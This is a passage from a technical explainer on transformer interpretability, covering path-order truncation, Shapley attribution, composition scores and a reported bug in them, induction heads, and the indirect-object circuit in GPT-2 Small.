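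A small marginal loss reduction does not necessarily mean that the term is small. The prediction may already have been good when the term was added, or the term may consist of large parts that cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found such cancellation in a small image classifier, where a neuron was very active but had little net effect because strong positive and negative paths from it nearly cancelled.

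A term can also appear to contribute more when it is added later. Suppose three tokens start with equal logits, order 1 lowers the logit of one wrong token by 5, and order 2 lowers the logit of the other by 5. The order added first reduces the loss by 0.40 nats and the one added last reduces it by 0.68, because lowering one wrong token's logit helps less while the other wrong token is still as likely as the correct one.

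Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, remove the dependence on sequence by averaging over all of them. For $K$ groups of terms, the value of group $k$ is

$$\phi_k=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\mathcal{L}(B_{\pi,k})-\mathcal{L}(B_{\pi,k}\cup\{k\})\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the possible sequences, $B_{\pi,k}$ is the set of groups that come before $k$ in sequence $\pi$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss with the given groups present. In the two-token example, order 1 gets $(0.645+0.295)/2=0.470$ nats and order 2 gets $(0.030+0.380)/2=0.205$. The two add up to the full reduction of 0.675.

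The amount of computation depends on the size of the groups. Orders 1 to 12 of a twelve-layer model have $2^{12}=4{,}096$ combinations to score. With frozen patterns and scales, this takes no further runs of the whole model. One saves each order's contribution to the final stream, adds up the chosen ones, and unembeds the sum. An exact calculation is infeasible for individual paths because, as Liu and colleagues note, each of $k$ paths requires $2^{k-1}$ combinations of the others. The two-layer model with 169 paths would need about $3.7\times10^{50}$ for each path. One can sample random sequences instead, but this introduces sampling error.

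Liu and colleagues propose a measure that takes less computation. It gradually increases the input from a baseline and adds up each path's effect along the way. It agrees with the Shapley values in a small nonlinear example they give. In the two-token example with frozen patterns, it splits the 0.675 nats in proportion to the logits, giving 0.506 to order 1 and 0.169 to order 2. This differs from the Shapley split, so even methods designed to share credit fairly can disagree.

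The ordinary sequence is enough to judge whether it is safe to stop at order 1, so neither method is needed for that. In the two-token example, stopping there increases the loss by 0.03 nats. Shapley values are useful for claims about how much the model relies on each order.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"How important is order $n$?" can mean three different things. In the two-token example, they have these answers:

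| Question | Terms kept | Loss for order 1 | Loss for order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the model up to order $n$? | Orders 0 to $n$ | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| How good are the order-$n$ terms alone? | Only order $n$ | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| What is lost if only order $n$ is removed? | All orders except $n$ | 0.313 (a rise of 0.295) | 0.049 (a rise of 0.030) |

Run $n$ gives the logits of the model with all paths up to order $n$. Subtracting the logits of run $n-1$ from those of run $n$ isolates the contribution of order $n$, and subtracting that difference from the full model's logits removes it. Longer paths remain, even those that begin with the same heads as a removed path.

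An order's marginal loss reduction equals the increase in loss from removing it only for the highest order. In a twelve-layer model, adding order 2 to orders 0 and 1 might reduce the loss a lot, while removing it from the full model barely raises the loss because orders 3 to 12 supply the same prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda explain such cases with logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough, so adding one alone helps but removing one from the full model does not raise the loss. An AND gate needs both components, so neither helps alone and removing either one eliminates the benefit of the pair.

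A test of order $n$ alone also has to specify whether the model keeps the direct path. Without the direct path, the model loses bigram statistics, and order $n$ may look worse than it would if added to a model that has them. This choice makes no difference in the two-token example, because the direct path gives both tokens the same logit.

### What a report of a truncation should state

- The model, its number of layers and heads, and how the count of order treats biases, position vectors and any MLPs.
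- Whether the attention patterns were frozen, and whether the normalization scales were frozen, both at the heads' inputs and before the unembedding.
- What replaced the dropped terms and, for averages, the text they came from.
- The measure, the direction of any KL divergence, and the baseline for order 0.
- The text, its length, and the rule for choosing which tokens to score.
- Which of the three questions the numbers answer, and the sequence in which the orders were added.
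- The full model's loss, the loss of every truncated run, and how much the results vary between tokens.

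## What the two-layer experiment found

Elhage and colleagues applied the repeated-run algorithm to one small model and found that its virtual attention heads together lowered the loss only a little. The model has two layers with 12 heads each. Each head uses 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional residual stream, and the model takes up to 2,048 tokens at a time. Its expansion has 169 terms: the direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual attention heads.

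They ran the truncation to check whether the virtual heads could be ignored, as the weights had suggested. They had scored how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head and found no significant V-composition. But the virtual heads could still matter in aggregate. If each of the 144 virtual heads lowered the loss by 0.005 nats and the effects simply added, together they would lower it by 0.72 nats, although none of them would stand out.

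### How composition scores work

A composition score compares the size of a product of two weight matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. The measure of size is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For V-composition between a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}.$$

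The scores for the other two kinds of composition use $W_{QK}=W_Q^{T}W_K$, the matrix that turns two residual stream vectors into an attention score. K-composition replaces $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ with $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and Q-composition replaces it with the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$. Elhage and colleagues then subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

Suppose $h_1$ writes with equal strength to 64 directions of the residual stream and $h_2$ reads with equal strength from 64 directions. The score then depends only on how many directions they share:

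| Overlap between the two heads | Score | Score minus random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 directions | 0.125 | 0.089 |
| 32 directions | 0.088 | 0.052 |
| As much as random matrices | 0.036 | 0 |
| None | 0 | −0.036 |

The baseline is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036, because two random heads in a 768-dimensional stream always overlap a little. A negative score means the second head reads less of the first head's output than it would by chance.

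The score also depends on how concentrated the heads are. If both heads used only the same single direction, the score would be 1, eight times the score for two heads that share all 64. So a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a lot of information passes between two heads. Dividing by the norms also removes each head's overall strength, and the calculation doesn't use any text, so the score can't show whether the first head ever writes anything useful to the shared directions, whether the second head attends to the positions where it does, or whether the result changes any likely token's logit.

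Judging by the published scores, the model seemed very simple. The only significant composition was K-composition with one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. Some second-layer heads, called induction heads, used this head's output to determine where to attend. Elhage and colleagues concluded that most of the other heads worked independently, so the model was roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams with a few induction heads added.

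### The loss reduction at each order

The truncated runs agreed with the V-composition scores. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* reports that the order-2 terms have "a pretty small marginal effect in this model". It shows the loss reductions for orders 0, 1 and 2 in a figure, but its text doesn't give the values in nats. A later summary, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), also gives no numbers, so it doesn't confirm the figure's values. The paper's text supports the following priorities, but no numerical ratio between the orders.

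| Terms | Number of terms | Conclusion of Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0, direct path | 1 | Worth studying |
| Order 1, first-layer heads | 12 | Lower priority than the second-layer heads |
| Order 1, second-layer heads | 12 | The main terms to study |
| Order 2, virtual attention heads | 144 | Low priority |

Order 2 is the highest order in a two-layer model, so its marginal loss reduction equals the increase in loss from deleting every virtual head. This is the right quantity for deciding whether an explanation of the model's average performance can leave out the virtual heads.

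The truncation is weaker evidence about individual virtual heads than about their total effect, because the heads' effects could cancel or be hidden on text that the order 0 and 1 terms already predict well. The composition scores complement the truncation by measuring each pair of heads, but they miss the accumulated effects that the truncation captures.

A further test could keep the attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, subtract each of the 144 virtual heads' terms separately from the full model's logits, and measure the loss each time. There are few enough terms for this to be manageable.

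### First-layer and second-layer heads

Elhage and colleagues also measured the single-head terms separately for each layer. As with the orders, they give the values in a figure and state only their conclusion in the text, which is to focus on the second-layer heads. Doing so and also ignoring the virtual heads would leave 13 terms to study instead of 169.

The first layer still matters, because the induction heads' attention patterns depend on one of its heads. Freezing the attention patterns preserves this influence even in a run that keeps only the second-layer single-head terms.

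As with the orders, the split between layers depends on which layer's heads are added first. One can measure the first layer's contribution by adding its heads to the direct path alone or by adding them after the second layer's. A large gap between the two values would mean that the layers' contributions overlap or complement each other.

Normalization makes it harder to compare individual terms whose paths run through different sets of layers. A first-layer head reads the embeddings divided by their own scale, while a second-layer head reads them divided by the scale of a stream that already contains the first layer's output. Elhage and colleagues treat these scales as variable weights on the paths and acknowledge that this makes the comparison difficult.

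### A bug in the composition scores

After publication, Elhage and colleagues discovered a bug in the library they had used to multiply low-rank matrices. For K-composition, they had meant to calculate

$$\lVert W_Q^{h_2\,T}W_K^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}W_V^{h_1}\rVert_F .$$

To save time, the library moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other, for example giving

$$\lVert W_K^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}W_V^{h_1}W_Q^{h_2\,T}\rVert_F .$$

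This kind of rearrangement is valid for the trace and for nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for $AB$ and $BA$. It isn't valid for the Frobenius norm. With

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

$AB$ is zero, but $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1. Both products have trace 0 and no nonzero eigenvalues, so a test using only the trace and eigenvalues would not reveal the mistake.

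The faulty formula happened to respond strongly to induction heads. It measured the extent to which a second-layer head's query came from the subspace that the first-layer head had moved information into. An induction head's query should come from that subspace, because the head compares the current token with earlier tokens that another head has moved. The formula therefore highlighted the connection between the induction heads and the previous-token head and filtered out other composition.

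The corrected scores show more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens instead of only the previous one. The connection with the previous-token head is as important as before. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that induction heads in other models often use more than one earlier head, so they consider the corrected scores consistent with their account of how these heads work.

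The correction overturns the claim that only one first-layer head takes part in significant composition. It also makes the description of most heads as independent skip-trigrams less certain, since that description relied on the same diagram. The bug affected the formulas for Q- and V-composition too, so the original V-composition scores can't justify ignoring the virtual heads. The written correction doesn't cover how those scores changed.

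The truncation result doesn't rely on any of these scores, because the algorithm never calculates the norm of a product of weights. Elhage and colleagues report that the bug affected only that diagram. They had intended the truncation as a second check on the V-composition scores, but after the correction it became the stronger evidence that virtual heads matter little in this model.

### Why large weights can have little effect

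Even a correct score based on weights can be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined this problem in a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP and about 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model in terms of virtual weights, each of which directly connects two nameable parts of it. For example, each entry of $W_UW_E$ is a virtual weight connecting an input token to an output logit. To include the MLP, they trained a transcoder to stand in for it, using 4,096 separate features. The rewritten model has about 331 million virtual weights.

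Virtual weights are different from virtual attention heads. A one-layer model has no virtual attention heads, so the study can't repeat the 2021 result, but it tests whether the size of a product of weights predicts its effect on the model.

To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model can't set each connection separately because they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so some large weights are side effects of fitting in so many connections. In this case, other paths usually give "utions" such a low logit that the weight hardly changes the prediction.

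Turner, Wu and Batson measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing it. Both helpful and harmful weights came in all sizes. For tokens following "IN", the median weight was about a third as large as the largest one, but its effectiveness was 1/10,000 of the maximum.

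They then removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a uniform guess, so removing 70% of the virtual weights gave up about 0.2% of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every level of pruning. But size isn't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favored plausible pieces of Chinese characters and were among the more helpful ones.

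These results are a reason to trust the truncation more than the composition scores when the two disagree. A composition score sums the squares of all entries in a product of matrices, including entries that never matter on real text. Subtracting a random baseline corrects for the average accidental overlap, but it can't identify which overlaps are accidental. A low score also doesn't prove that an effect is negligible, because an important signal might use only one weakly shared direction.

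Even a successful truncation leaves a lot to interpret. In the study, keeping 30% of the 331 million virtual weights leaves about 99 million, more than 30 times the original model's parameter count. In the 2021 model, keeping orders 0 and 1 reduces 169 terms to 25, but each remaining term is still a matrix with billions of entries and is no easier to read than before.

### Whether anyone has repeated the experiment

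No one seems to have published a repeat of the truncation on a public attention-only model with two to four layers, although the experiment would take little compute. The summary of follow-up research on Elhage and colleagues' page, which runs to February 2023, lists several reproductions of the general results about induction heads and a preliminary investigation of head composition, but no new measurement of the loss by path order.

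*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) uses a related method for a narrower question. It tests and refines hypotheses about induction heads in an attention-only transformer by intervening on specific paths. These interventions can show whether a proposed path explains a behavior, but evidence for an account of induction heads doesn't show that all the virtual heads together contribute little.

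*Talking Heads* (2024) uses composition between heads to choose what to investigate in a larger language model. Head 8.3 had the strongest composition with a later head under study, so the researchers looked for passages in which 8.3 gave at least half its attention to one token. In these passages, it often attended to a token that could plausibly continue the text. Composition scores work well for finding candidates for closer study, but they don't provide the missing measurement of how much the virtual heads affect the loss.

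A useful replication would train several models from different random starting points and report the loss of every truncated run. Elhage and colleagues observe that small two-layer models often, but not always, have a simple composition structure. Some also develop a head that attends further back than the previous token. A result from one model, even if correct, can't show how much the contribution of virtual heads varies between training runs.

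### Why the authors expected a different result in larger models

Elhage and colleagues limit their conclusion to small two-layer models and suggest that virtual heads could matter much more in other models. One reason is that deeper models have more virtual heads. Another is that an ordinary head has more capacity than a small task needs. It has one attention pattern and, in this model, 64 dimensions for moving information. Finding earlier pronouns to determine whether a text is in the first or third person may need far fewer dimensions. A model could handle such a task by combining two heads that it already uses for other purposes.

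As a possible sign of this, they also mention that they often find heads that attend to the previous token, but not heads that attend two tokens back. A virtual head made of two previous-token heads may make a dedicated two-tokens-back head unnecessary. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by removing that virtual head and checking whether the model gets worse at predictions that depend on the token two places back.

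## Composition through attention patterns, which path order does not count

In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, virtual attention heads matter little, but the second layer still depends heavily on the first. This dependence works through the attention patterns, which the truncation takes as given, so path order does not count it. An order-1 term can therefore be the last step of a longer computation. Elhage and colleagues stress that their result shows only that V-composition is unimportant in that model, and is no evidence about Q- and K-composition.

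### How an induction head works

Suppose a model reads the tokens A B C D A and should predict B, because B followed A the first time. An induction head can do this with the help of a head in the layer before it:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At position 2, it adds information about A to the residual stream, in directions separate from those that hold B.
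2. In layer 2, the induction head computes a key at every position. Its key matrix reads the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 means roughly "the token before me was A".
3. At position 5, the induction head computes a query from the current token, A. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there.
4. The head's OV circuit copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of B.

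If there is no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

The information that reaches the logits is B. It travels from the embedding at position 2 through the induction head, so its path has order 1. The information about A also passes through a head, but it ends up in a key and affects only the attention pattern.

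Suppose the match gives position 2 an attention score of 4 and every other position scores 0. After the softmax, position 2 gets 93% of the attention. Without the previous-token head, all five positions would score 0 and get 20% each, so the induction head would copy an equal mixture of all five. Run 1 of the truncation reuses the recorded 93%, so the loss reduction it assigns to order 1 includes the benefit of the first layer's effect on the attention pattern.

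The two heads also form a virtual attention head, which would carry A from position 1 to position 5. This order-2 term is close to zero if the induction head's values do not depend on the directions that the previous-token head writes to. The pair can therefore be essential to the model even when its virtual head contributes almost nothing.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes evidence of a different algorithm in GPT-2. In this algorithm, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position vector. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one, and attends to B. B's path to the output again has order 1, so truncating by path order can't distinguish this algorithm from the one with shifted keys.

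Olsson and colleagues also tested whether a shifted key is all that an induction head needs from an earlier layer. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary one-layer models never develop much in-context learning, the improvement in predictions as a model sees more of a text, but one-layer models with mixed keys did. V-composition requires a second layer, so the shift in the keys seems to be the important contribution.

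In a comment published alongside the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a more direct test on two-layer attention-only models. His team replaced individual heads' attention scores with idealized ones and compared the result with removing the head. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches or to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

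### Expanding the attention scores

Elhage and colleagues apply the same expansion to attention scores as to logits. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and let $u_i^g$ be what first-layer head $g$ adds there. Leaving out position information and constant factors, a second-layer head gives source position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij}=\Big(e_i+\sum_g u_i^g\Big)^{T}W_{QK}\Big(e_j+\sum_g u_j^g\Big).$$

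The left bracket is the query side and the right bracket is the key side. Multiplying them out gives four groups of terms:

$$s_{ij}=e_i^TW_{QK}e_j+\sum_g u_i^{g\,T}W_{QK}e_j+\sum_g e_i^TW_{QK}u_j^g+\sum_{g,g'}u_i^{g\,T}W_{QK}u_j^{g'} .$$

The first term compares the two tokens directly. The second group is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the fourth uses both. With 12 first-layer heads, the groups have 1, 12, 12 and 144 terms. The total, $13^2 = 169$, happens to equal the number of paths in the model's logits, but these terms all belong to a single second-layer head.

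In a deeper model, both brackets contain all the paths through earlier layers. With 12 heads per layer, the scores of one head in layer 12 have $13^{22}$ terms, or about $3.2\times10^{24}$, even when the patterns of all earlier heads are frozen. Keeping only low-order paths in the logits does not reduce this number.

An induction head relies mainly on one K-composition term, which Elhage and colleagues write as $\mathrm{Id}\otimes A^{\text{prev}}\otimes W$. The identity means that no information has moved between positions on the query side. $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous-token head's attention pattern, which moves information on the key side, and $W$ compares the two resulting tokens. If $W$ has mostly positive eigenvalues, identical tokens tend to match, just as positive eigenvalues in an OV circuit suggest copying. Every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues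 in both $W$ and its OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition, which does not guarantee positive eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue result was a real test of the mechanism.

The expansion of the scores is exact if the normalization scales stay fixed, but the softmax prevents the attention pattern from being expanded the same way. Suppose a head chooses between two positions. With equal scores, each gets 50%. If Q-composition gives the correct position a score lead of 2, its share rises by 38 percentage points to 88%. K-composition with the same lead would do the same on its own. Together they give a lead of 4 and a share of 98%, whereas adding their separate gains to the original 50% would give an impossible 126%.

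### Taylor's ten terms

To show what composition is possible, Taylor sets this obstacle aside and counts ten terms for two layers, treating each layer as one block. The second layer has three inputs (queries, keys and values), and each can come from the embeddings or from the first layer's output, which gives $2^3=8$ terms. The other two are the direct path and the first layer alone.

| Term | What the second layer reads from the first | Order with frozen patterns |
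|---|---|---|
| Direct path | – | 0 |
| Layer 1 alone | – | 1 |
| Layer 2 | Nothing | 1 |
| Layer 2 | Queries | 1 |
| Layer 2 | Keys | 1 |
| Layer 2 | Values | 2 |
| Layer 2 | Queries and keys | 1 |
| Layer 2 | Queries and values | 2 |
| Layer 2 | Keys and values | 2 |
| Layer 2 | All three | 2 |

Freezing the patterns merges the eight second-layer terms into two. One contains the four whose values come from the embeddings, and the other contains the four whose values come from layer 1.

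Splitting the blocks into individual heads makes the difference much larger. With 12 heads per layer, each second-layer head has 13 possible sources for each of its three inputs, which gives $12\times13^3=26{,}364$ terms. Adding the direct path and the 12 first-layer heads brings the total to 26,377, compared with 169 when the patterns are frozen.

Taylor warns that people should check empirically whether low-order terms explain most of the relevant behaviour. The same introduction illustrates the problem with a handmade induction head, in which a previous-token head and a matching head, joined by K-composition, produce the right attention pattern on a repeated sequence of random vectors. But in a complete model this would be only one of many terms, and the other weight matrices would have to suppress the competing terms for the algorithm to work as designed. Truncating the logits by order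 can't check whether they do, because it uses the finished attention patterns.

### How to isolate Q- or K-composition

Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of their algorithm could isolate Q- or K-composition, without spelling them out. In a two-layer model, one could do it like this:

1. Run the model normally and save the outputs of the first-layer heads.
2. Run it again, but subtract those outputs from the stream that the second-layer heads use to compute keys. Leave their queries and values unchanged. The rise in loss measures K-composition.
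3. Repeat step 2 for the queries instead of the keys, to measure Q-composition.
4. Repeat it for both together.

The last step matters because either kind of composition can largely make up for the loss of the other. In the two-position example, removing only Q- or only K-composition lowers the right position's share from 98% to 88%, while removing both lowers it to 50%. Subtracting one first-layer head's output at a time would show which heads are responsible.

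Another shortcut is to deliberately leave the attention patterns unfrozen in the ordinary truncation code. With the normalization scales frozen, the loss of this faulty run 1 minus the loss of the correct run 1 is the combined effect of Q- and K-composition on the single-head terms.

K-composition is harder to isolate in deeper models. The values and queries of a head in layer 3 depend on attention patterns in layer 2, which K-composition may have affected. Removing K-composition only from layer 3 would leave that earlier influence, while removing it everywhere would also change the layer 3 head's values and queries. The experimenter has to choose one and report which.

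### Removing a head with and without its effect on attention

Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways to ablate a head, both of which delete its output. In a full ablation, later heads recompute their attention patterns without that output. In a pattern-preserving ablation, later heads keep their patterns from the original run, so the ablation removes the head's contribution to their values but not its influence on where they attend.

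In an attention-only model with frozen normalization scales, a pattern-preserving ablation subtracts every path through the chosen head. In the two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, ablating a head in either layer subtracts 13 of the 169 terms: one first-order term (the head alone) and 12 second-order terms (virtual attention heads).

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, at many points in training. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the loss on the 500th token ends up about 0.4 nats lower. This improvement appears abruptly, early in training, at the same time as induction heads.

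The pattern-preserving ablations showed that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest this is because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. Damaging its general knowledge would make it rely more on context for those tokens, which would increase the measured difference in loss between early and late tokens.

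This result fits the low-order picture of the two-layer model, since induction heads affect the output mostly through single-head terms. But it doesn't mean that induction heads produce in-context learning on their own. A pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head keeps the attention patterns that depend on it, so the head can look unimportant. A full ablation would also remove the shifted keys. The difference between the two losses would measure how much the head matters through its effect on later attention patterns.

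The evidence weakens in larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues) has no ablations of its full-scale models and calls the ablation evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive. It also notes that removing one head can understate its importance when another does something similar. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an example from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Disabling one induction head barely affected the model's performance on inputs with a pattern, but disabling more than three effectively stopped it from detecting the patterns.

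In large models, heads outside the simple two-head circuit also influence induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested heads whose activity could be used to decode the hidden context of a sequence. Setting these heads' outputs to zero made the induction heads worse at learning from the context where to attend. Removing the same number of random heads harmed the model's predictions much less. Freezing the attention patterns would have completely hidden the effect on the induction heads.

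### A chain of four heads in GPT-2

Path order can fail to count even V-composition if the result is used to compute an attention pattern. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found such a case in GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". On average, the model's logit for the correct name is 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name.

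To find the responsible heads, they used path patching. This method replaces a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes to later components. They could thus change what one head contributed to another's queries and leave its other uses alone. Working backwards from the logits, they found this chain:

| Earlier heads | Later heads | Later input | What the connection does |
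|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Keys | Lets the second "John" find the token after the first |
| Induction heads and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Values | Passes on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Name-mover heads | Queries | Steers attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | None; they write to the logits | – | Copies "Mary" |

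Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, while the induction heads attend to the token just after the first "John". The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the sentence's subject, John.

For the last step, Wang and colleagues showed that name movers copy names in general, since their OV circuits put the input name among the five highest logits in more than 95% of samples. For the query link, patching the four S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". For the value link, patching the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads using sentences with altered position information did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much, so the useful signal is almost entirely the position of "John" rather than the name itself.

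Two previous-token heads affect the answer through the induction heads' keys. Wang and colleagues left out the closer analysis of the weights that would confirm this composition. They also didn't work out how the induction heads produce a position signal, which is different from copying the next token.

The longest chain passes through four heads, but the copied name "Mary" passes through the values of only one. In an attention-only model with the same circuit, the path that carries the name to the logits would have order 1. The induction heads connect to the S-inhibition heads through V-composition, but the result enters the name movers' queries and does not have to reach the logits itself. With frozen patterns, removing the corresponding virtual attention head's contribution to the logits would hardly affect the answer. Reporting both the path order and the length of the longest chain would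 give a better idea of how the circuit works.

GPT-2 also has MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left unchanged and whose role they didn't explain. Their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the average logit difference when they replaced everything outside it with averages. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. For some specially chosen sets of heads, the two logit differences were then up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit omits parts that the model can use.

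Some of those parts are backup heads. When the researchers removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Freezing all attention patterns would block any part of this takeover that depends on heads changing where they attend, so the name movers could look more necessary than they are in an ordinary run.

### The same task in a smaller attention-only model

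A task doesn't always need the long chain that a large model uses for it. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained small models on a symbolic version of the two-name task. A one-layer model with one head couldn't solve it, but a one-layer model with two heads and the same number of parameters solved it perfectly. A two-layer model with one head per layer developed composition across its layers.

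The single-layer solution has no composition, so truncation at order 1 reproduces it exactly. An order-1 truncation of the two-layer model might also perform well, but the second layer's attention patterns could still depend on the first layer's output. The two models could then have the same order-1 score even though the two-layer model does more serial computation.

The symbolic task is simpler than English sentences. The study didn't vary the sequence length or include several interdependent clauses. It also didn't find when two heads stop being enough and a model needs the longer chain that Wang and colleagues described. The single-layer result shows that the basic choice between names doesn't require that chain, but GPT-2 may need it to handle the variety of real text.

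### Why one layer is more than a set of skip-trigrams

Even without composition, an attention pattern can contain a computation that the order-1 terms don't show. In a one-layer model, the softmax makes each source token's effect depend on the other tokens, since more attention to one token means less for the rest. The model is therefore not a sum of independent skip-trigrams.

Suppose the training data contain only four texts: "red cat is yes", "red dog is no", "blue cat is no" and "blue dog is yes". The model must predict the last word. It can't do this by adding up independent effects of the earlier words. If each colour and animal contributes a fixed amount to the lead of "yes" over "no", the contributions of "red" and "cat" must have a positive sum, and so must those of "blue" and "dog". The total of all four is then positive. But "red" with "dog" and "blue" with "cat" must each have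 a negative sum, which would make the same total negative. The word "is" can't help, because it contributes equally to every text.

Two heads in one layer can solve it with these attention scores and effects:

| Source token | Score in head 1 | Effect if head 1 attends to it | Score in head 2 | Effect if head 2 attends to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | −20 | None | 20 | None |
| blue | 20 | None | −20 | None |
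| cat | 0 | Raises "yes" | 0 | Raises "no" |
| dog | 0 | Raises "no" | 0 | Raises "yes" |
| is | −20 | None | −20 | None |

Head 1 attends to "blue" if it is present, and so contributes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the animal and gives the right answer for "red". Head 2 does the same with the colours swapped. Changing the colour therefore reverses the answer by changing which head is active. With frozen patterns, however, the terms that carry "red" and "blue" through these heads are all zero.

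Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attention pattern depends on all the possible source tokens. Their tables of skip-trigrams are still useful, but a large entry in the QK table means only that a token gets a high attention score. How much attention it receives also depends on the scores of the other source tokens.

Two parts of the simple reading survive. Once a head gives a source token a certain amount of attention, the token's effect on the logits depends only on that amount and the OV circuit. And the ratio between the attention to two positions depends only on their own scores:

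$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}=e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}} .$$

A third token can reduce the attention on both, but it can change this ratio only in a model with more than one layer, where earlier heads may carry information about that token into the queries or keys.

To test how much these interactions matter in a trained language model, one could replace each head's softmax with weights that depend only on the source and present tokens, fit those weights on ordinary text, and measure the rise in loss on new text. A small rise would support reading the model as skip-trigrams on that kind of text. An order-1 truncation can't provide this evidence, because in a one-layer model it always reproduces the full output.

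### Reading attention scores as pairs of features

Tracing every score back to tokens quickly becomes impractical, as the $13^{22}$ terms for one late head show. An alternative is to stop at the residual stream just before the head and describe its vectors with features, which are directions that researchers can try to interpret. If $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, and $f_a(i)$ is its strength at position $i$, then

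$$x_i=\sum_a f_a(i)\,d_a+\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the features miss. Apart from terms that involve this error, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_{a,b}f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;d_a^TW_{QK}d_b .$$

For an induction head, an important feature pair would be "the current token is A" on the query side and "the previous token was A" on the key side. For a name mover head in GPT-2, a query feature meaning "avoid John" might combine with a key feature for John to make a negative contribution to the attention score. With 50 active features at each position, each attention score has 2,500 feature pairs, regardless of how many layers are below.

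These pairs suggest why a head attended where it did, which is part of what a truncation or an attribution graph leaves out when it freezes attention patterns. They don't identify the earlier heads that produced the features. Finding those heads would require tracing each feature back through the layers, for example with path patching, which involves approximations.

Each pair's contribution to the attention score also has to be compared across source positions. If a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3 and their weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If it adds 3 at every source position, the softmax cancels it and the attention pattern doesn't change. An explanation of why a head attends to one token instead of another should therefore list the pairs that contribute to the difference between the tokens' scores.

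## How added layers shift the balance between short and long paths

When Elhage and colleagues truncated their two-layer model at order 1, they dropped only the order-2 terms, because no path in that model passes through more than two heads. Each extra layer makes a new order possible and adds paths to existing orders, so the balance between short and long paths could shift even if every head worked as before. How far it shifts depends on how much each layer adds to the residual stream and whether the terms reinforce one another.

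### A calculation with one number per layer

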